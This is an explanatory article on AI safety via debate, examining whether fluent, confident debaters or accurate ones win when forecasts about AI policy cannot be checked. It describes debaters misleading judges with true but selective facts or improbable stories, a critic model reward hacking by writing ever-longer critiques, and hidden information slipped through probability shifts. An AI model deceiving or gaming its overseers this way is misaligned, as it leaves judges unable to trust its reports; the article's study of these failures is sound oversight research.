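# Does persuasiveness or accuracy win AI debates over forecasts that cannot be checked?

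## Debate between AI systems and forecasts that cannot be checked in time

AI safety via debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to keep supervising AI systems once they become more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the method for training systems on tasks too complicated for a person to assess directly.

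Most experiments on debate use questions with known correct answers, so the experimenter can score the judge. Many public policy questions depend on forecasts, and the decision must be made before anyone knows whether the forecasts were right. The judge then has little to go on except the arguments, and may prefer a confident, fluent debater with a vivid story to one who gives well-founded probabilities and admits doubt.

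### How a debate runs

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a statement the judge can assess, so the judge does not have to consider everything relevant to the choice.

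The game is zero-sum, so whatever reward one debater gains, the other loses. Reward here is the score used in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used such a scheme at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their model writes a solution to a mathematics problem and then, in a second role, criticises it. A weaker judge model votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes favour the solution, the writer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The calculation does not use the correct answer. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, because the debates were meant to shape how the model answers.

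Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where the claim holds, a debater who lies to the judge will tend to lose to an equally able opponent, so training should push both debaters towards honesty. A judge who could never have found the answer alone might still see which side's argument withstood criticism. The hope is that weaker judges can supervise stronger systems, with a person judging systems that know more, or last year's model judging this year's.

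Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, one adviser argues to the judge unopposed, and the experimenters assign that adviser the wrong answer half the time. This is a pessimistic model of ordinary AI use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a judge in a consultancy.

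Experimenters also differ over who picks the sides. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, and both may choose the same one. Michael and colleagues assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one system propose an answer and left a critic free to agree with it. The choice matters a good deal for forecasts, because two honest debaters might both put the chance of an event at 10%, and assigning them opposite sides prevents them from agreeing.

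In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges stated a probability for each answer, and each debater's score was the logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's side. The judge's score was the logarithm of the probability given to the *correct* side, minus a small penalty for every extra round, and the judge learned the correct answer after each debate. Without an answer key, the debaters' scores could still be computed, but the judge's could not. Debaters would still be rewarded for persuading the judge, but the judge would no longer be rewarded for being right or have feedback to learn from.

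### A licensing rule for large training runs

Suppose a government is considering whether to require licences for large AI training runs, the long computations that produce developers' most capable models. Two AI systems debate whether adopting this rule in 2027 would lower the chance of a major AI-caused accident by 2040. One argues that it would, perhaps because inspectors would find dangerous models early. The other argues that it would not, perhaps because developers would move abroad. The judge's verdict goes to a minister who must decide in 2027.

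The minister's decision has a factual branch and a value branch. The factual branch covers how likely the accident is with the rule and without it. The value branch covers how good or bad the outcomes would be, including how much delay, expense and state control people should accept for a given reduction in risk. Two ministers who agree that the rule would cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 7% (invented figures) can still disagree about adopting it.

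It is easy to ask the wrong question even about the factual branch. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose forecasters predict how many people will die if the government mandates masks, and how many if it does not. The difference between the two forecasts need not equal the effect of the mandate, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may therefore predict more deaths with a mandate.

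The same thing can happen with the licence. Suppose AI development is equally likely to turn out calm or alarming. In the calm case, the chance of an accident is 2% without the licensing rule and 1% with it; in the alarming case, it is 20% without and 10% with. The rule halves the risk in both cases, but if the government adopts it in 80% of alarming cases and only 20% of calm ones, the chance of an accident is 8.2% in futures with the rule and 5.6% in those without it, so the rule looks harmful. To avoid this, Karger and colleagues have forecasters assume that the policy takes effect at once, with everything else held equal in the short run. The licensing question should likewise compare the same world in 2027 with and without the rule.

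### Four obstacles to checking

A forecast is unverifiable if nobody will know its outcome before the decision that depends on it, or if nobody will ever know it. The licensing question faces four obstacles, and no single remedy addresses all of them.

The plainest obstacle to checking a forecast is delay. The minister decides in 2027, but the forecast period runs to 2040. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, counts long-term forecasts among the reports that nobody can verify in practice, since the people who asked may not live to see the answer. Thirteen years is less than a lifetime, but training a debater requires a reward now. Short delays do much less harm. A firm that wants an honest forecast of next quarter's demand can promise to pay the forecaster according to its accuracy, because the actual figure will soon be available.

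Waiting does not help to check a forecast about the policy that the government turns down. If the government adopts the rule and no accident follows, nobody will observe whether one would have happened without it. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, could score forecasts of this type only by moving them into a computer strategy game. They copied a saved game, changed one civilisation's government in the copy, and continued playing to see what happened, which cannot be done with a real country.

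The rarity of major accidents is a separate problem. Even someone who could observe the right policy for the full thirteen years might see one major accident or none. No accident is the most likely outcome whether the true chance was 10% or 1%. Estimating a frequency requires many comparable cases, and here there may be only one. Lehmann observes that catastrophes also distort forecasters' incentives, because someone who will be paid only if the firm survives has every reason to report that the risk of bankruptcy is zero.

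Finally, a question may be worded too vaguely to resolve. If a software fault in a hospital network killed forty people, for example, judges could disagree about whether the accident was major and whether AI caused it. Even careful question writers have this problem with questions that run for only a few months. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of questions that the forecasting platform Metaculus has had to annul at about 8%. The paper's automated system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after filtering. An expert who resolved 100 of the remaining questions by hand still had to annul three, because the sources named in them had not published the data.

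Careful drafting can remove most of the vagueness from a question. For example, a reader in 2040 could look up whether there had been "an accident that kills at least 100 people and that an official inquiry attributes to an AI system." But this question is narrower than what the minister wanted to know, and it still concerns a rare event, thirteen years away, under two policies of which the country will try only one.

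### Scoring a probability

Persuasiveness is how often, or how far, an argument moves the judge towards its side, whether or not that side is right. An experimenter can measure it on any question by asking for the judge's opinion before and after the argument. Accuracy can be measured only by comparison with a fact. A verdict is accurate if it agrees with the answer key, while the accuracy of probabilities is how closely they match what happens over many questions.

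Calibration is one part of accuracy: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures accuracy more fully. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens, and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

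Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. About 29% of the events in the question set of Bosse and colleagues happened. A forecaster who knew that figure and gave it as the probability for every question would have been perfectly calibrated but quite uninformative, with an average Brier score of about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model they tested, had a better score of 0.134 because it could also tell more likely events from less likely ones.

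None of this works on a single question. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so neither result contradicts a forecast of 70%. Bosse and colleagues describe the outcome as a single draw from the distribution the forecaster was trying to state, and they conclude that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many questions. A short calculation shows roughly how many. If the true chance is always 70%, saying 70% earns an average Brier score of 0.21 and saying 60% earns 0.22, where lower is better. But on any one event, the 70% forecast scores either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse, and these swings are much larger than the average gap of 0.01. It takes roughly 340 independent events before the expected gap is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

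A single outcome can be misleading when one forecaster is overconfident. Suppose one forecaster says 70% for events that happen seven times in ten, and a rival says 95%. The rival gets the better score each time the event happens and a much worse one in the other three cases, so the rival's average is about 0.27 against 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who saw only one outcome would usually conclude that the overconfident forecaster was better. So even a minister who could look ahead to 2040 would not learn from the outcome which debater had given the better probability.

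### What might decide the verdict

Persuasion may decide the debate. With nothing to compare the forecasts against, the judge may rely on a confident tone, smooth prose or a detailed story of how the accident would unfold. Kenton and colleagues saw a crude form of this even on mathematics problems whose answers they knew. Until they capped the length of the critiques, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time. If persuasion decides the licensing debate, swapping the two sides' styles of delivery while keeping their probabilities the same should tend to reverse the verdict.

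Accuracy may still help a debater win when a forecast cannot be checked. A forecast about 2040 rests partly on claims about the present and the past, such as how many firms train models at the relevant scale or what earlier licensing regimes achieved, and an opponent can expose a false one. Results on questions with known answers are somewhat encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. For forecasts, similar evidence would be that debaters with better records on resolved questions win more often than opponents who write equally well.

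The verdict may instead depend mostly on what the judge already believed, with neither persuasiveness nor accuracy having much effect. Irving and colleagues list this first among their reasons to worry and call it belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. A minister who thinks regulation is useless would then read both sides and find the case against the licence stronger. An experiment can detect this only if it records opinions before the debate starts, as Carro and colleagues did. Their human judges did change their minds, but about scientific and technological developments that most of them knew little about. Many people hold settled views on government regulation, and if those views decide the verdict, the outcome depends largely on who is chosen as judge.

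## Why truth is expected to win a debate, and what a forecast takes away

Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This depends on three conditions, and a liar can win if any of them fails. A false claim has to contain a flaw or rest on another claim that contains one. The opponent has to find the flaw, and the judge has to recognise it once the opponent points it out.

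All of them hold in a debate about counting prime numbers. Alice announces how many primes there are below a million, a figure the judge has no time to check. She must also say how many are below half a million. If her total is wrong, her count for the lower or the upper half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob again says which part she has miscounted, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks of this kind could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer this as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real systems and human judges.

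"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment that used pictures instead of language. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, an image classifier. Each program claimed a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Given six pixels chosen by the debaters, it chose the honest program's digit 88.9% of the time. In those debates, the lying program had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without that requirement, the figure fell to 74.4%.

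The debaters could choose misleading pixels, but they could not show false ones. Irving and colleagues regard this constraint as essential, because nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. Likewise, nobody in the licensing debate can yet check whether a major accident will happen by 2040.

Chance also lets a debater mislead the judge without saying anything false. In 2018, Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a simulation in which every step involves random noise. A dishonest debater could choose the noise so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. A story about how licensing leads to disaster could mislead in the same way. The opponent would find no false step, because the error lies in treating one unlikely path as typical. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

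*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed debate rules that can handle chance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the procedure. One debater, Alice, states the probability of each step, and the other, Bob, may challenge any of her figures. They jointly generate the random number that decides what happens next, so neither can choose it. If Bob challenges a figure, the judge draws many independent samples of the disputed step and compares their average with Alice's figure. The formula for the number of samples gives millions, even for a computation whose answer shifts no more than the underlying probabilities do. The judge can in principle draw that many when the same question can be put to a person or a search engine repeatedly, but the years from 2027 to 2040 will happen only once, so the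 judge can't sample them.

Holland and colleagues point out that debaters keep some freedom even when the judge can test their probabilities by sampling. The test has a margin of error, so a debater can shift each probability slightly and still win. In the researchers' mathematical model, these shifts can gradually convey information about a matter the judge did not need to decide. Debaters arguing about 2040 have much more freedom, because there is no sample average to show when a probability is too far off.

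The 2018 claim is still an assumption in more recent work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI system doing research inside a company would not sabotage it. One of its four main claims is that a system that performs well in debate is mostly honest. The sketch also identifies open research problems that need to be solved before the whole argument could be compelling.

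### When the accurate answer is the most persuasive

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, used a simple model called feature debate to work out when the accurate answer wins. In this model, the world is a long list of facts, called features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The debate is about a quantity, also between 0 and 1, that depends on some of these features. Both debaters know the whole list, and they announce their answers before taking turns revealing features, N each. The judge starts out knowing how likely every possible world is, and calculates the expected value of the quantity from the features revealed.

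If the judge's final estimate is f and the two answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater's score is

|f − a₂| − |f − a₁|.

The second debater's score is the negative of the first's, so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about individual features because the opponent could expose such a lie and the judge could check it.

The accurate answer wins if it depends on no more than N features. Either debater can then reveal all of them alone, so neither gains by announcing a different answer. This guarantee fails if the answer depends on even one more feature. The error can then reach 1, the maximum, and on some questions it averages one half.

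Suppose, for example, that a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, and that all ten do. The judge initially gives each condition an even chance, and each debater has five turns. The honest debater reveals that five of the conditions hold, while the opponent states irrelevant facts. The other five conditions still have even chances, so the judge puts the chance that the claim is true at 1 in 32. The wrong answer wins although both debaters said only true things. The debater defending the licence might have the same problem if the rule works only when inspectors are competent, developers comply and nobody moves training abroad.

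A debate can also run out of time for other reasons. Kovařík and Carey describe questions on which the judge's opinion swings back and forth with every new fact, and others on which a dishonest debater keeps raising plausible problems that the honest one must use turns to answer. They suggest reversing the speaking order as a test. If the result changes much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

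One version of their model comes close to forecasting. The question is how likely some hidden fact is, and the debaters can reveal evidence about it but never the fact itself. The accurate answer is the probability that all the evidence supports. Kovařík and Carey assume that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other given the hidden fact, so their effects add up when the judge works in log-odds. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and likelier claims have positive values. The judge's calculation is

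final log-odds = starting log-odds + the strength of each piece of evidence revealed.

The strength of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability if the hidden fact is true and its probability if the fact is false. Each debater does best by presenting the strongest evidence for one side. The judge's remaining error depends on how much the evidence the debaters had no time to present favours one side over the other.

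So debate can reach the right probability even if nobody ever learns the outcome. But this model assumes the judge knows how strong every piece of evidence is. Suppose the minister starts with a 10% chance of a major accident, and both debaters agree that near misses at AI developers doubled last year (the figures here are invented). If such a rise is three times as likely when an accident is coming as when it is not, the minister should move to 25%. If that ratio is 1.5 instead of three, the minister should move to 14%, and if it is six, to 40%. An opponent can check whether near misses doubled, but the right ratio is much harder to establish because there are few past cases from which to estimate it.

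### Experiments with an answer key

Debate's early successes were in reading comprehension. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judge had not. Up to a third of each speech could be quotations, which the software certified as word for word from the story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same type of question and quotation check, but all the debaters were language models. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument and a model picked the most persuasive. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

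| Experiment | Debaters or consultants | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Much of the benefit of debate seems to have come from the quotations. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as the human debaters and often repeated passages, which may explain why debate gave no advantage when GPT-4 debated. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judge was less accurate without quotations, and more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, so the debaters' prose had helped the wrong side. They warn that without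 verified evidence a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

Style mattered less when the judge had quotations to rely on. Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly two dozen human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. They found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of them, and they listed rhetoric and style as a cause in only 8%, or about two debates. This is encouraging for debates over documents, but their judges started near 50/50 and had no personal stake in the stories. They did not test political questions or judges with strong opinions.

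Khan and colleagues also asked whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. They held a tournament among twenty AI debaters and gave each two Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect ones. Debaters did better when defending the correct answer, and the gap was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, notes that the AI judge in those consultancies believed the adviser about 90% of the time, which made it too easy to exploit. He reports that debate kept its advantage over consultancy when he and his colleagues trained a better-calibrated judge.

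The agent score difference measures truth's advantage in a debate. It is a debater's score when defending the true answer minus its score when defending the false one. With the logarithmic scores that Michael and colleagues used, it equals the log-odds that the judge gives to the true answer. If the judge puts 80% on the truth, the difference is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2. A difference of zero means that defending the true answer gives a debater no advantage. Researchers need an answer key to calculate the difference, because otherwise they can't tell which score belongs to the true answer.

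Debate is less clearly useful when the judge has no quotations to check. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, took 128 questions from each of nine sets and used weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, but its benefit over letting the judge answer alone depended on the task. Debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, though less than letting the judge read the article. On questions in mathematics, logic and other subjects where everyone had the same information, the benefit was small or absent. The judge could check the reasoning on those questions only within its own limited ability.

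Newer models have done better on such tasks. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested code, logic puzzles and competition mathematics, where the critic could give the judge something concrete, such as an input on which a program fails or an inconsistency in a puzzle's grid. On logic puzzles, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy when Gemini 3.1 Pro argued and the weaker Gemini 3 Flash judged. With two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, the gain was 7.6 points on code and 2.5 on mathematics. A pairing with a much weaker judge, Qwen3-4B, gained only 0.6 points on code, which could easily be chance. These gains are over consultancy, so they do not overturn Kenton and colleagues' finding about judges who answer alone.

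The critic could also agree with the proposed answer. In a comment on the post, Julian Michael objected that this looked more like a grading aid than an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. They also suspect that their judges often endorsed the critic without checking, despite instructions to verify solutions themselves. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Being able to check an answer therefore helps only if the judge does so, or if something else keeps the critic honest.

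*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports the experiment closest to a policy dispute. It used factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people often already hold strong views, and found that debate helped people judge the claims. This partly addresses the worry that judges keep their existing beliefs. But unlike the question in the licensing debate, these claims already had factual answers, and a debater defending the right one could appeal to existing evidence.

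### Which checks survive in a forecast debate

A judge can check quotations almost as well when the debate is about a forecast. If a debater says that a safety inspector reported three serious faults, the judge can look for the passage in the report. An accurate quotation can still mislead by leaving out what comes next. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same report can supply the missing passage, and this works just as well when the main question is about 2040.

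The judge can also still check data about the present and the past, such as the number of companies above the proposed threshold, though this may take longer. The judge can ask for the records and the rule used to count the companies. Khan and colleagues expect debates outside reading comprehension to need such sources, but they leave open how well debate will work with a large body of evidence. They also warn that models may know things that are hard to cite or verify. A confident statement about what usually happens in regulated industries might contain real knowledge, but the judge should not treat it like a verified record.

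The judge can check arithmetic without waiting for the outcome. If an accident requires three events in a row, and a debater gives each a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If the debater says 30%, the opponent can point out the mistake. The judge can also catch a debater who gives an accident a 12% chance by 2035 but only a 10% chance by 2040, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

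Forecasting has a partial equivalent to a program's test case. A debater might present a computer model of how companies respond to licensing, which the opponent can run to find programming errors and show that the result changes when one assumption changes. This checks whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not whether companies in the 2030s will behave as the model assumes.

The judge cannot check the final inference from the evidence to a probability. Two forecasters may accept the same records, quotations and calculations but put the chance of an accident at 5% and 20%. Each can criticise the other's reasoning, for instance by proposing a better comparison with past technologies, but neither can point to a passage, a failed test or a count that settles which number is right. In the story experiments, the judge also had to draw an inference from the quotations, but the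 story contained facts that could contradict a wrong one. The researchers also knew the answer, so they could measure how often judges drew the right conclusion.

How much debate helps with a forecast depends on what the debaters disagree about. Checking may settle most of a dispute that arose because one debater miscounted the companies. But if they agree on all the facts and disagree only about what those facts imply for 2040, checking may settle nothing, and a judge might then decide by how well each side presents its case.

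### Checked evidence against presentation

A small model shows how this could affect the verdict. It is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers that nobody has fitted to data:

log-odds that the true side wins = checked evidence + presentation advantage.

For a forecast, the "true side" is the debater whose probability is closer to what the available evidence supports, whatever happens in 2040. Checked evidence is positive when the facts the judge can verify favour that side. Presentation advantage is positive when the true side is more fluent, confident or vivid than its opponent, and negative when less so. If L is the total, the true side wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ).

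| Checked evidence | True side presents better (+1) | Equal presentation (0) | True side presents worse (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 92% | 82% | 62% |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% |

With checked evidence of 1.5, the true side usually wins even when it presents its case worse. With no checked evidence, the better presenter wins 73% of the time, whether or not that debater is right. The true side is likely to lose when its disadvantage in presentation is larger than the checked evidence in its favour.

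Training might reward presentation more when the judge can check less. Moving from worse to better presentation raises a truthful debater's chance of winning by 30 percentage points when checked evidence is 1.5, and by 46 points when it is zero. Letting two copies of the same model debate may even out their presentation, but with no checked evidence the judge would then pick the better forecast only by chance.

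Most forecast debates would probably fall between the two rows, because the judge can check some of the evidence. With checked evidence of 0.4, for example, the true side wins 80% of the time when it presents better and 35% when it presents worse. The model is crude because it treats evidence and presentation as separate. In practice, a clear explanation may help the judge understand a calculation, and an impressive style may stop the judge from checking it. The model also doesn't account for a judge who has learned from resolved forecasts which arguments tend to be reliable.

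### If true claims are easier to argue

True claims may be easier to present persuasively, because an honest debater can describe what is there, while a liar has to invent something that fits everything else the judge might learn. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters describe a picture that the judge cannot see. Alice truthfully says that a green spot is a cat's eye. Bob, who claims that the picture shows a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would leave more green above or below the spot, so Bob needs another lie. If this happens often, true claims will tend to be more persuasive even before the judge checks anything. In the illustrative model, with an average presentation advantage of 0.5, the truth would win about 62% of the time with no checked evidence.

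*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports some evidence that AI models argue better for what they believe. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded, which is a cruder version of the same effect. Developers had trained these models to be honest and helpful, which may explain some of the effect. If so, the advantage might shrink as developers train models to win. Khan and colleagues saw this in consultancy, where selecting more persuasive arguments helped advisers with the wrong answer more than advisers with the right one. In debate, selection helped the correct side more, but those debaters could use verified quotations.

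A forecast also removes much of what makes lying difficult. Bob has to explain why the rest of the picture does not look like grass. But a debater who puts a risk at 20% when the evidence supports 5% does not have to invent any facts about 2040, and no details from 2040 are available to contradict the number. The debater may also sincerely believe the 20%, and arguing for what it believes would make its mistaken forecast more persuasive.

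## Confident forecasters against calibrated ones

If outcomes were available, they would penalise a debater who overstates a probability, though only over many questions. The size of the penalty follows from a general formula for the Brier score. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, then

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. For the rival in the earlier example, who says 95% when the true chance is 70%, the penalty is 0.25² = 0.0625, which raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.2725. The penalty is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster paid according to the Brier score does best by reporting the probability they believe.

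On 70% of single questions, the rival still gets the better score. To find out how many questions would expose the overconfidence, compare the expected gap with the chance variation around it. The 95% forecast scores 0.0875 better than the 70% forecast when the event happens and 0.4125 worse when it doesn't. These two values lie 0.5 apart, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.229. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.229/√n. The expected gap reaches 1.645 standard errors when

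0.0625 = 1.645 × 0.229/√n, which gives √n ≈ 6.03 and n ≈ 36.

With 36 questions, the calibrated forecaster has the better average about 95% of the time. With ten questions, the figure is about 85%.

It takes more questions to identify the better forecaster when events are rare. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while a rival says 1%. The rival scores better on 90% of single questions, and the calibrated forecaster's expected lead reaches 1.645 standard errors only after about 120 questions. The licensing debate has one question, and its outcome will arrive thirteen years after the decision. The true chance q affects a forecaster's score only through outcomes, so without them there is no penalty (p − q)² for stating a probability p that differs from q, and a debater's reward depends on how the judge reacts to p.

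### What the rules allow a debater to claim

Some debate formats exclude the calibrated answer. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of a major accident by 2040, and the rules assign one debater "yes" and the other "no". Neither debater may defend 10%. The "yes" debater has to make an unlikely event sound likely, and the "no" debater has no reason to mention the risk.

The judge could still reach 10% if the debaters' exaggerations cancelled out, as courts hope will happen when they hear a lawyer for each side. But if the "yes" debater claims 90% and the "no" debater claims 5%, the judge would have to lower the first figure by 80 percentage points and raise the second by only 5. A judge who splits the difference instead arrives at 47.5%. Opposed advocates can therefore make a one-sided question look evenly balanced, and because the forecast can't be checked, this judge can't learn from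 the outcome how far to correct each of them.

The scoring also pushes debaters to overstate their case. Under the logarithmic scores that Michael and colleagues used, a debater gains one point each time the judge's probability for its side doubles. If "yes" has a 10% chance of being right, the "yes" debater earns a point by moving the judge from 10% to 20%, even though this makes the judge less accurate. A debater that admits the chance is only 10% forgoes that point, and the score doesn't reward it for being candid.

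A better format would let each debater defend a probability. Debaters could then argue for calibrated uncertainty, and two honest debaters could agree on it. But the judge's approval would still differ from accuracy. Suppose one debater says 10%, which is right, the other says 25%, and the judge settles on 30%, perhaps because the second debater spoke with more conviction. Under the rule in Kovařík and Carey's model, the debater closer to the judge's estimate wins, which here is the one who said 25%. An accuracy reward would favour the debater who said 10%, because that forecast has a lower expected Brier score (0.09, compared with 0.1125 for 25%).

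In this format, a debater does best by predicting the judge's final estimate. That prediction is also the accurate answer if the judge tends to end up at the right probability, but if the judge's estimate moves towards whoever sounds surest, training will reward sounding sure. For more than twenty years, psychologists have studied whether people respond to human advisers this way.

### The confidence heuristic

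Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments that closely resemble the contest between 70% and 95%. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other always favoured the same direction as the first but gave more extreme probabilities, such as 80% for a stock that the calibrated adviser put at 65%. Both advisers were right about the direction of 18 of the 24 stocks.

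About two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. The students also thought this adviser knew more and, in one experiment, had made more correct calls, although both advisers had made the same number. Price and Stone attributed this to what they called the confidence heuristic, the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge.

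These students saw what happened to the stocks, and they still preferred the worse-calibrated adviser. They may have judged the advisers one stock at a time. Suppose, as a simplification, that the calibrated adviser had said 75% every time and the extreme one 90%. The calibrated adviser would have had the better average Brier score over the 24 stocks, 0.1875 against 0.21. But a student who compared the advisers stock by stock would have seen the extreme one come closer to the outcome on 18 of the 24.

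Competition may make advisers even more confident. Isegoria's *People prefer confidence to expertise* (2009), a blog post reproducing a press report, describes an experiment by Don Moore of Carnegie Mellon University. Volunteers earned cash by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they could buy advice from one of four other volunteers. They could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers, and the advisers' answers grew more precise as the game went on. This trend disappeared when the guessers only decided whether to buy advice.

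Two debaters competing for one verdict are in much the same position as Moore's rival advisers, while a consultant has no rival. So debate might produce more overconfidence than consultancy on questions where the opponent cannot expose it. This is speculative, because a debater can at least ask a rival to justify a 95% forecast, whereas Moore's advisers could not criticise each other.

### What feedback changes

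In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied an adviser's confidence and accuracy separately. They asked 184 participants to estimate people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by dividing probability among 14 ten-pound bands. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, then named one band and stated a confidence level, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unconfident ones. For the first five photographs, some participants had an adviser who was always right, and others had one who was always wrong by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs.

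With this feedback, confidence made accurate advisers more credible and inaccurate advisers less credible. Participants gave accurate advisers an average credibility rating of 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were not. They gave inaccurate advisers 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they were not. The advisers' accuracy had a large effect on how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice, but their confidence made no clear difference.

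Sah and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 377 people and varied the feedback. After each photograph, some participants learned how close the adviser had been and others learned nothing. A third group could buy this information with one of the lottery tickets they earned for accurate estimates. The table shows how far participants moved from their own first estimate toward the adviser's recommendation, as a fraction of the distance between the two, so 1 means they adopted the advice completely.

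| Feedback | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

With free feedback, the difference between confident and unconfident advisers was small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, participants moved almost all the way to the confident adviser's answer, whether or not it was right. A minister judging a forecast about 2040 gets no feedback either. Sah and colleagues mention political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, conditional or far off to assess.

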